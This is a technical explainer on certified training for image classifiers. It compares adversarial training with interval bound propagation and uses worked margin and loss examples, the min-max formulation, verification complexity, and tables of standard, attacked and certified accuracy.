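# Certified training: minimising a worst-case loss to keep predictions fixed within an L-infinity ball

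## The property sought: one correct label throughout the ball

Certified training trains a neural-network classifier so that, for many inputs, a computer can prove that no small change to the input will produce a wrong label. Researchers have developed it mostly on images, where "small" means that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed amount. Each training step computes a guaranteed bound on the network's worst output for any change in that range, then adjusts the weights to bring this worst output closer to the correct label. Adversarial training has the same aim, but it uses the worst input found by a search, which may miss worse ones, so it provides no proof.

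Both methods respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that a network misclassifies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attack shifted each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

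### Logits, margins and the loss

A classifier of this kind takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which here yields about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how far the output is from the right answer. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. For the cat, the loss is about 0.14.

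The margin of the true class y over another class i is the difference between their logits. The cat's margins are 2 over "dog" and 4 over "truck", and a prediction is correct exactly when every margin is positive. Writing m_i for the margin over class i, one can express the cross-entropy loss through the margins alone:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

The loss falls towards zero as the margins grow. If any margin is zero or negative, its term in the sum is at least 1, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. A loss below log 2 therefore implies a correct prediction. A correct prediction can still have a larger loss. With ten classes, the loss is close to log 10, about 2.30, when every margin is positive but very small.

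### The ball and the property

A proof about "small changes" to an input x has to define which changes count. This field uses the L-infinity ball, which contains every input x' that differs from x by at most epsilon, the perturbation radius, in each coordinate. With epsilon = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other pixel value in the image can change by as much at the same time, independently. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 values can change. Even if only whole steps of brightness are allowed, each value that isn't near the ends of the scale has 17 options, and the ball around a single image can contain about 10 to the power 3,780 different images.

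Papers write the same radius in different ways. Mądry and colleagues write it as 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write 8/255, which is about 0.031. A radius of more than half the pixel range is not useful because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an adversary could then turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the label.

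The property that certified training seeks is that the true class has the highest logit at every point of the ball. In the notation of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, where f(x')[j] is the logit of class j at the input x', it reads:

$$\forall x' \in B_\epsilon(x): \quad \arg\max_j f(x')[j] = y$$

Leaving ties aside, this is the same as a condition on one number, the smallest margin over all wrong classes and all points of the ball:

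$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; \min_{i \neq y} \big( f(x')[y] - f(x')[i] \big) > 0$$

So a verifier, a program that tries to prove the property, only has to find the sign of this minimum. For each wrong class, Gowal and colleagues take the largest amount by which its logit could exceed the true class's logit, and require this amount to be at most zero. On CIFAR-10 this gives nine conditions per image, all of which must hold for the guarantee. The cat above has comfortable margins at x, but if some x' in its ball has the logits 1.5 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", the smallest margin is at most −0.3 and the property does not hold.

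### A constant prediction is not enough

The property stated above requires the network to give the true label y everywhere in the ball, so the prediction must be both invariant on the ball and correct at x. This is stronger than invariance alone, which requires only that the label be the same throughout the ball, even if it is wrong. People often describe the goal as "the prediction does not change", which covers only invariance. A network that labels an image of a cat as a dog under every allowed perturbation is invariant at that image. A constant classifier, which returns the same label for every input, is invariant at every radius but useless.

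The training loss has to distinguish predictions that are constant and correct from those that are only constant. The exact worst-case loss at a training example x is the highest cross-entropy loss the network reaches anywhere in the ball around x, measured against the true label. Because x lies in the ball, this loss is never lower than the ordinary loss at x, so a network cannot reduce it by being consistently wrong. If it is below log 2, every margin is positive throughout the ball and the property holds. On ten equally common classes, a network with constant output has an average loss of at least log 10, or about 2.30, which it reaches by giving each class a probability of one tenth, while a network that is correct throughout its balls can approach zero. Gowal and colleagues use guaranteed bounds to build a vector of worst-case logits, with a lower bound for the true class and upper bounds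 for all the others, and compute the cross-entropy between that vector and the true label.

This gives the constant solution a high loss, though training can still end there. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack converged to predicting one fixed class, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. A network too small to separate the balls around its training images may be unable to reach a worst-case loss below 2.30.

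TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, shows what changes when the label drops out of the comparison. Its objective for one example is

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

where λ sets the balance between the terms. The label y appears only in the ordinary loss on the left. The term on the right compares the network's output at x' with its own output at x, whatever the label is. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* describes this penalty as

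 the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs at x and at x'; in practice, the same 2020 paper adds, a few steps of a gradient method stand in for the exact maximum. The divergence is zero for any network with a constant output, and zero for the cat that the network calls a dog with equal confidence everywhere in the ball.

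Zhang and colleagues build a small example in which the collapse happens. Inputs lie evenly on the line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width epsilon. The classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but a perturbation can move any input into a stripe with the other label, so its error under perturbation is 100%. The classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, with or without perturbation. As the weight on the penalty grows, the solution of the TRADES problem tends to this constant classifier. However, 50% is also the lowest error under perturbation that any classifier can reach in this example. Comparing the worst case with the true label rules out the constant classifier only where the data allow a better one, which requires that differently labelled inputs mostly lie outside each other's balls.

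A label-free penalty can also use unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues note, and its weight directly controls the balance between accuracy and stability. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at a radius of 0.031, increasing this weight, 1/λ, from 1 to 6 raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.14% to 56.61% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 88.64% to 84.92%. The ordinary loss term in the objective kept these networks far from giving every image the same answer.

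### The min-max problem

Averaging the exact worst-case loss over the data gives the training problem that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of the subject:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and the expectation is over inputs and their true labels; in practice, one averages over the training set. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the point in the ball where the network does worst, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low even at that point. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald and to robust optimisation. Cross-entropy loss is used instead of a count of errors because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, minimising the count directly is NP-hard in general, even when epsilon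 is zero.

If the inner problem could be solved exactly, training would produce its own certificates, since a worst-case loss below log 2 proves the property for that example. The network's activation functions make an exact solution difficult. Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are active (positive) and which are inactive, the network is linear, and a standard linear program can find the smallest margin for that case. But the pattern changes from point to point within the ball, and n units have up to 2^n patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each, for which 2^n is about 10 to the power 90. Their solver avoids most of that enumeration because it considers a unit's active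 and inactive cases separately only when necessary. The largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues also argued that no method is likely to remove the difficulty entirely. They proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large class of problems for which no one knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof encodes a logical formula as a network. Each input coordinate represents a true-or-false variable, small groups of ReLUs compute whether each clause is true, and the output reaches a stated range only if some input makes every clause true. A fast verifier could therefore quickly solve logical satisfiability, which is known to be NP-complete.

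Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the original proof set no limit on the number of digits needed to write down a candidate input, and that its encoding of truth values as real numbers could go wrong. They repaired both faults and proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also traced the difficulty to the number of ReLU units, because capping that number makes verification solvable in polynomial time, however many input coordinates there are.

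NP-hardness concerns the worst networks and inputs, and solvers often do much better on particular ones. But training requires solving the problem for every example on each of many passes through the data. When testing finished networks, Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images took that long, a single pass would take 347 days on one machine. Practical methods therefore replace the inner maximum with something faster to compute. This can be a lower bound from an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, or a guaranteed upper bound.

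### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers report three figures for a trained network. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the true label has the highest logit throughout the ball. Both robust figures count an input only if its prediction is correct as well as stable, so a classifier that gives every input the same label scores only on inputs that have that label. Gowal and colleagues put the verified error of such a classifier at 99.9% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so its certified accuracy is 0.1%.

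For the same network, test inputs and radius, certified accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy. If a verifier proves the property at some input, every point in the ball has the correct label, so no attack confined to the ball can succeed and the input also counts as empirically robust. This requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never declares the property proved when it is false. The bound does not apply between different networks, so one network's certified accuracy may well exceed another's accuracy under attack.

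The true share of inputs at which the property holds lies between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy, and either can differ noticeably from it. Empirical robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. At an epsilon of 0.3, one of Mądry and colleagues' networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps from one starting point. The same network scored 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. Even a long attack can miss a misclassified input. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, at an epsilon of 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network labelled a two.

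Certified accuracy errs in the other direction, because a verifier may fail to prove that a prediction stays fixed even when it does. A complete verifier would settle every case given unlimited time, but evaluations set a time limit. When their exact solver ran out of time, Gowal and colleagues tried a simpler approximate proof. If that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable, whether or not an attack existed.

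## Adversarial training and certified training: estimating the worst case from below and from above

The two training methods bracket the exact worst-case loss much as attacks and verifiers bracket the share of robust inputs. Adversarial training minimises the loss at a point that an attack has found, which cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. Certified training minimises a loss computed from guaranteed bounds, which cannot fall below that maximum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put both facts in one line. With cross-entropy written through the margins, it reads:

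$$L(f(x_{adv}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

Here x_adv is the point the attack found, and m̲_i is a proven lower bound on the margin over class i over the whole ball. The three quantities are the adversarial loss, the exact worst-case loss and the certified loss.

The left inequality holds because x_adv is one of the points over which the maximum is taken. The right inequality holds because, at every x' in the ball, each margin is at least m̲_i. Cross-entropy falls as margins grow, so replacing the margins with their lower bounds cannot lower the loss.

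The exact worst-case loss is never higher than the certified loss, so training that lowers the certified loss lowers an upper bound on the worst case. Lowering the adversarial loss gives no such guarantee, because the change in weights may only have made the attack worse at finding the maximum.

### One step of adversarial training

For each image in a batch, Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point of the ball and repeat the update

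$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step α in the direction that raises the loss, however small the gradient is. The projection Π then returns the point to the ball. For an L-infinity ball, this means clipping each coordinate separately, so a value above x_i + epsilon is set to x_i + epsilon.

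On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at its original value of 120 and whose gradient stays positive reaches its upper limit of 128 after four steps and remains there. The other three steps are useful for pixels whose gradient changes sign.

The trainer then computes the loss at x_adv with the label y, takes the gradient with respect to the weights while holding x_adv fixed, and updates the weights. This ignores that changing the weights would also move the worst point. Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD is only approximate. They rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.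 *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with code, reports that in practice the method works better the closer the attack comes to the maximum.

To see how close PGD comes to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but at similar losses, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses, though they grant that isolated higher maxima may exist. The experiment is good evidence about gradient-based attacks but weaker evidence about the exact maximum, because gradient searches are poorly suited to finding such isolated maxima.

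The adversarial loss can be very misleading when the attack is weaker. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step of size epsilon from x. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network against this attack, the average loss on the perturbed training images fell to about 0.006. The network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack but 0.0% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that the one-step attack produces, which the network can overfit.

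PGD with random starting points is much harder to overfit, but it can fail too. When Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network on Euclidean balls, which they had not used in training, PGD found few adversarial examples even at large radii. An attack that uses no gradients found many more. They suggest that the network's first layer had probably learned to threshold pixel values, which leaves PGD with little gradient to follow.

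### One step of certified training

Certified training starts with the range of each pixel value, from x_i − epsilon to x_i + epsilon. Without any search, the trainer computes layer by layer a range that contains every value each neuron can take (the next section gives the arithmetic). At the output, this gives a lower bound m̲_i on the margin over each wrong class, and the trainer evaluates the cross-entropy on these bounds as if they were the margins of a real input.

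The code of *From adversarial examples to training robust models* computes the upper bound on the worst-case loss with a single call to the ordinary loss function, passing it a vector with 0 for the true class and −m̲_i for each other class. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states that this is valid if the loss rises with every wrong class's logit and stays the same when a constant is added to all logits. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

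The bounds depend on the weights through additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the trainer can differentiate them as it does the network's output. An update can increase m̲_i by increasing the actual margin or by narrowing the computed ranges. Narrowing the ranges has no equivalent in adversarial training, whose loss does not use them.

Suppose a network with three classes has lower bounds of 0.5 and 1.0 on its two margins. The certified loss is log(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−1.0), or about 0.68. If PGD on the same ball ends at a point with margins of 1.2 and 2.5, the adversarial loss is about 0.32. The exact worst-case loss lies between 0.32 and 0.68.

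### What a low loss proves

A cross-entropy loss below log 2, about 0.693, is possible only if every margin is positive. The certified training loss of 0.68 is below that threshold, so every bound m̲_i is positive, which certifies that the prediction is correct throughout the ball.

An adversarial loss of 0.32 is further below the threshold, but it only proves that the network classifies x_adv correctly. Other points in the ball could have any loss. An attack can disprove the property, however, by finding an x_adv that the network misclassifies.

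With two classes, the certified loss is below log 2 exactly when the one margin bound is positive. With more classes, checking whether the loss is below log 2 misses some certified inputs. If all nine bounds of a ten-class network equal 1, the label is provably fixed, yet the certified loss is about 1.46. Nine equal bounds must exceed log 9, about 2.20, to bring the loss below log 2. With a thousand classes, equal bounds must exceed about 6.91. Verifiers therefore check the sign of each margin bound instead of the loss.

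The average certified loss over many images also gives a guarantee, though a much weaker one. No loss is negative, and each image without a certificate has a loss of at least log 2, so the share of such images is at most the average divided by log 2. The tutorial's MNIST network, trained with interval bounds at an epsilon of 0.1, had an average certified loss of about 0.35 at the end of training. An average of that size guarantees certificates for only about half the images. When the tutorial checked the margin bounds image by image on the test set, only 9.67% of images lacked a certificate.

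### Linear classifiers with two classes

For a linear classifier with two classes, the adversarial loss and the certified loss are equal. The margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i. Each δ_i can be anything from −epsilon to epsilon, so the smallest possible product is −epsilon·|w_i|. A perturbation can reach all these minima at once, because the coordinates vary independently. Therefore

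$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x') = m(x) - \epsilon \, \|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 has a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 at x = (0.5, 0.4). The L1 norm of w is 3, so for epsilon = 0.1 the smallest margin in the ball is 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, at (0.4, 0.5). An attack finds this corner in one step of size epsilon because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. Interval arithmetic gives the same minimum. The first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and contributes 0.8 to 1.2, and the second lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and contributes −0.5 to −0.3, so the margin lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The adversarial, exact and certified losses are therefore all log(1 + e^−0.3), about 0.55. The prediction stays correct for any radius below 0.6 / 3 = 0.2.

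Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their one-step attack is exact in this setting, and that the worst-case training loss therefore has a closed form. For each example it is log(1 + exp(epsilon·‖w‖₁ − m(x))). This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the norm is subtracted from the margin inside the logarithm, so it has almost no effect on examples whose margins are already large.

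The formula also explains why small changes to many pixels cause so many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under perturbations with an epsilon of 0.25. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weights had an average absolute value of 0.01, such a perturbation could reduce the margin by 0.25 × 784 × 0.01 = 1.96. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) confirms that the sign attack is the strongest possible against a linear model under an L-infinity limit. It adds that steps along the gradient itself cause nearly the same error rate with less Euclidean distortion, so the worst point depends on the choice of ball.

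### Why the estimates separate

With three or more classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even in a linear model, because the margins can reach their minima at different points. Suppose the example above has a third class, and the true class's margin over it is −x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.3. At x = (0.5, 0.4) this margin is also 0.6, and its minimum is also 0.3, but the minimum occurs at (0.6, 0.3), the opposite corner from (0.4, 0.5). The certified loss combines both minima, giving log(1 + 2e^−0.3), or about 0.91. No point in the ball has a loss that high. The highest is about 0.79, at the corner (0.4, 0.3), where both margins are 0.5.

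Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same effect for L1 weight decay with several classes. The penalty is computed as if an attacker could perturb each output independently, although a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights. In the linear example, the gap affects only the loss. Each margin bound is still exact and both minima are 0.3, so a verifier that checks signs correctly certifies that the label is fixed.

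Hidden layers introduce errors on both sides. Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

on the ball from −1 to 1 around x = 0. The margin falls in both directions from the centre, to 0.2 at x = 1 and to 0.7 at x = −1. PGD with small steps from a negative starting point ends at −1 and reports a loss of about 0.40. The exact worst-case loss, at x = 1, is about 0.60. Interval arithmetic gives the first ReLU a range from 0 to 1 and the second the same range, then assumes that both can equal 1 at once, which no input allows. Its bound on the margin is 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3, for a certified loss of about 0.85. The prediction is correct throughout this ball, but the interval bound cannot prove it.

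If the constant is 0.8 instead of 1.2, PGD from the left still ends at a correctly classified point, with a margin of 0.3, while the input x = 1 is misclassified, with a margin of −0.2. A second run from a positive starting point would find this error. A real image can be perturbed in far more directions, and restarts may not be enough, as with the handwritten eight that Gowal and colleagues examined.

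### How far apart they are in trained networks

The size of the gap depends greatly on how the network was trained. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a small MNIST network trained with PGD at an epsilon of 0.1 had an error rate of 2.86% under a 40-step attack. Interval bounds certified none of the test images at that radius, so the true worst-case error rate could be anywhere between 2.86% and 100%. The bounds became useful only at radii below 0.001. A similar network trained on the bounds had an error rate of 7.79% under the same attack and a certified error of 9.67%, which narrows the range to less than two percentage points. However, it misclassified 5.15% of unperturbed digits, compared with 0.85% for the PGD-trained network.

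Interval bounds are the crudest way to certify a network, so a stronger verifier might do much better on the PGD-trained one. De Palma tested this on harder data, including TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, which are collections of small images with more classes than CIFAR-10. He used a verifier that repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases, and allowed it up to 600 seconds per image. He compared pairs of networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, training one against a ten-step PGD attack and the other with a loss that includes interval bounds. The second network also learned from the internal features of the first, which raised its accuracy, so the differences in standard accuracy would probably be larger otherwise. He measured empirical robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks.

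| Data and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy, first 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
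| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Certified | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two networks perform almost equally well under attack, but the verifier certified only 6 of 500 images for the adversarially trained network and 322 for the certifiably trained one. At 8/255, the certifiably trained network's certified accuracy is within about one point of its accuracy under attack, so robustness is undecided for only about one image in a hundred. However, its accuracy on unperturbed images is 23 points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Someone worried only about known attacks would prefer the adversarially trained network in every pair.

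The last column covers only the first 500 test images, whereas the accuracy figures cover the whole test set, so the two should be compared with caution. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack for the same network, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. Over the full test sets, De Palma's certifiably trained networks averaged 27.61% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet and 14.12% on ImageNet64, so the first 500 images are unusually easy for TinyImageNet and unusually hard for ImageNet64. He used the smaller sample because verifying adversarially trained networks is slow. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images ran to the time limit, verifying a single network would take 69 days.

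Certified accuracy was only 1.2%, but many of the other images may well be robust. AutoAttack failed on 73.26% of the test images, and for nearly all of these the verifier found no proof in the time allowed. The adversarial loss does not penalise loose bounds, and Melis and colleagues describe the resulting networks as complex and hard to verify. The TinyImageNet network trained with PGD is a partial exception, with 17.4% of images certified. Its small radius probably helps, since narrower input ranges leave fewer ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. But the ImageNet64 network had the same radius, and the verifier certified none of its 500 images.

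## Computing the worst-case prediction with interval bounds

Of the common ways to compute the margin bounds that certified training needs at every step, interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation. It derives a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) traces the arithmetic to work by Sunaga in 1958 and Moore in 1966. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP in 2026, even though its bounds are fairly loose.

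### From the input box to the worst-case logits

The L-infinity ball is a box, with one interval per coordinate, so the input needs no approximation. Either the lower and upper bounds or the centre μ and radius r describe a box, where r is half the width of each interval. At the input, the centre is x and every radius is epsilon.

Many networks first normalise each pixel value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and the radius must then be divided by the same standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. Mistakes in this conversion change the problem being solved. Gowal and colleagues left another group's results out of their main comparison because differences in normalisation had led to different radii.

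An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Gowal and colleagues pass a box through it with two matrix products:

$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1}$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The radius follows from the argument that gave the term epsilon·‖w‖₁ for the linear classifier, applied to each output in turn: the i-th output can move by at most the sum of |W_ij| r_j. The bias shifts every point equally and leaves the radius unchanged.

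The bounds of the new box are μ_k − r_k and μ_k + r_k. De Palma computes the same bounds by splitting W into its positive part W₊ and negative part W₋. The lower bound of the output is W₊ times the lower bound of the input, plus W₋ times the upper bound, plus b. Computing both bounds this way takes four matrix products, which is why Gowal and colleagues prefer centres and radii for affine layers.

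Lower and upper bounds are easier to compute for activation functions. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its lowest and highest values on an interval are at the endpoints. For example, it maps [−0.1, 0.3] to [0, 0.3]. The same holds for sigmoid and tanh. Checking only the endpoints can miss the minimum of a function that falls and then rises. On [−1, 2], for example, x² is 1 and 4 at the endpoints, but its minimum is 0.

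After the last layer, every logit z_i has a lower bound and an upper bound. The vector of worst-case logits combines the least favourable of these:

$$\hat z_i = \begin{cases} \underline z_i & \text{if } i = y \\ \overline z_i & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

If the true class y still has the highest entry in the worst-case vector, the prediction is correct throughout the ball. The certified loss is the cross-entropy of this vector. When epsilon is zero, every interval shrinks to a point, so the certified loss equals the ordinary loss.

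### A network with two hidden neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$z_{true} = h_1 + h_2, \qquad z_{other} = 2h_1 + 0.3$$

The input is x = (0.5, 0.4) and epsilon is 0.1. At x itself, the hidden neurons have values 0.1 and 0.9, the logits are 1.0 and 0.5, and the margin is 0.5.

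The first layer's weights are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so each neuron's absolute weights add up to 2 and each radius is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Before the ReLU, the intervals are centred at 0.1 and 0.9, so they are [−0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 1.1]. ReLU raises the lower end of the first interval to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.3] and h₂ in [0.7, 1.1]. The interval for h₁ is now centred at 0.15, although h₁ equals 0.1 at x. After the ReLU, the centres no longer match the network's activations, so the ordinary logits require a separate pass.

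The true logit is at least 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 and at most 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4. The other logit is at least 0.3 and at most 2 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. The worst-case logits are therefore 0.7 for the true class and 0.9 for the other. This gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin, so IBP in this form cannot certify the prediction.

The prediction is in fact correct throughout the ball. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin simplifies to

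$$(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.3 = 2x_2 - 0.3$$

This margin is smallest when x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.3. When x₁ < x₂, the first hidden neuron is inactive and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. Both inputs are then at least 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.5. The exact worst margin is therefore 0.3.

### Why the bound is sound but loose

The interval bound on the margin can be lower than the true minimum but never higher. Every input in the ball lies in the first layer's input box. Each layer's output bounds are the minimum and maximum over its whole input box, so if that box contains every value the layer can receive, the output box contains every value it can produce. Applying this layer by layer shows that the final box contains every reachable vector of logits. It may also contain vectors that no input produces, but these can only lower the computed minimum of the margin, so a positive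 bound still proves that the prediction is the same throughout the ball.

The unreachable vectors appear because a box does not capture how neurons depend on one another. In the example, h₁ reaches 0.3 only at the input (0.6, 0.3), where h₂ is 0.9. The lowest value of h₂, 0.7, occurs only at (0.4, 0.3), where h₁ is 0.1. Both inputs give a margin of 0.3. The hidden box also contains the pair h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.7, which no input produces.

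The first layer enlarges the square of inputs and rotates it by 45 degrees into a diamond. The smallest upright box around the diamond has twice its area. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) use such rotations in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to illustrate what numerical analysts call the wrapping effect. Each rotation makes the box √2 times as wide. Eight rotations return every point to its starting position, but the final box is 16 times as wide as the original.

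The layers of a real network can increase the widths much faster. If a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, its radius is ten times that of its inputs. Three such layers can multiply the radius by up to 1,000. Gowal and colleagues report that intermediate bounds can grow extremely large in larger networks, which is the main reason they raise epsilon gradually during training.

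ReLUs add to the problem when their input interval contains both negative and positive numbers, as it does for h₁. Such a ReLU is called unstable because it may be active or inactive within the ball. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows that IBP then allows any input in the input interval to be paired with any output in the output interval. For h₁, these pairs fill a rectangle 0.4 wide and 0.3 high, with an area of 0.12, although the true pairs lie on a bent line. The smallest convex shape containing that line is a triangle with an area of 0.015, one eighth as large. Tighter relaxations use shapes of this kind to keep more of the relation between input and output, but they take longer to compute.

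### Eliding the last layer

In the example, part of the looseness comes from bounding the two logits separately. The lower bound of the true logit uses h₁ = 0, while the upper bound of the other logit uses h₁ = 0.3, but h₁ cannot have both values for the same input.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by eliding the last layer, which means merging it with the subtraction that produces the margin. Both operations are affine, so together they form a single affine layer. In the example, the margin becomes

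$$z_{true} - z_{other} = (h_1 + h_2) - (2h_1 + 0.3) = h_2 - h_1 - 0.3$$

This is at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1 over the hidden box. The bound is now positive, so it certifies the prediction. It is still below the exact value of 0.3 because the box includes the unreachable pair of hidden values.

In general, let w_y and w_i be the last-layer weights of the true class and a wrong class, and let μ and r be the centre and radius of the last hidden box. The bound with elision is

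$$\underline m_i = (w_y - w_i)\cdot \mu + b_y - b_i - |w_y - w_i| \cdot r$$

Without elision, the last term is (|w_y| + |w_i|)·r, which is never smaller. Elision changes the bound only for neurons whose weights for the two classes have the same sign. Each of these raises the bound by twice the smaller absolute weight times the neuron's radius. The weights on h₁ are 1 and 2 and its radius is 0.15, so it adds 2 × 1 × 0.15 = 0.3, the whole increase from −0.2 to 0.1.

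The table gives the two-class loss, log(1 + e^−m), for each margin m. It also gives the largest epsilon at which the margin stays above zero for this input.

| Margin used | Value at epsilon = 0.1 | Loss | Positive for epsilon below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin at x | 0.5 | 0.474 | – |
| Exact worst margin | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.25 |
| Interval bound with elision | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.125 |
| Interval bound without elision | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.067 |

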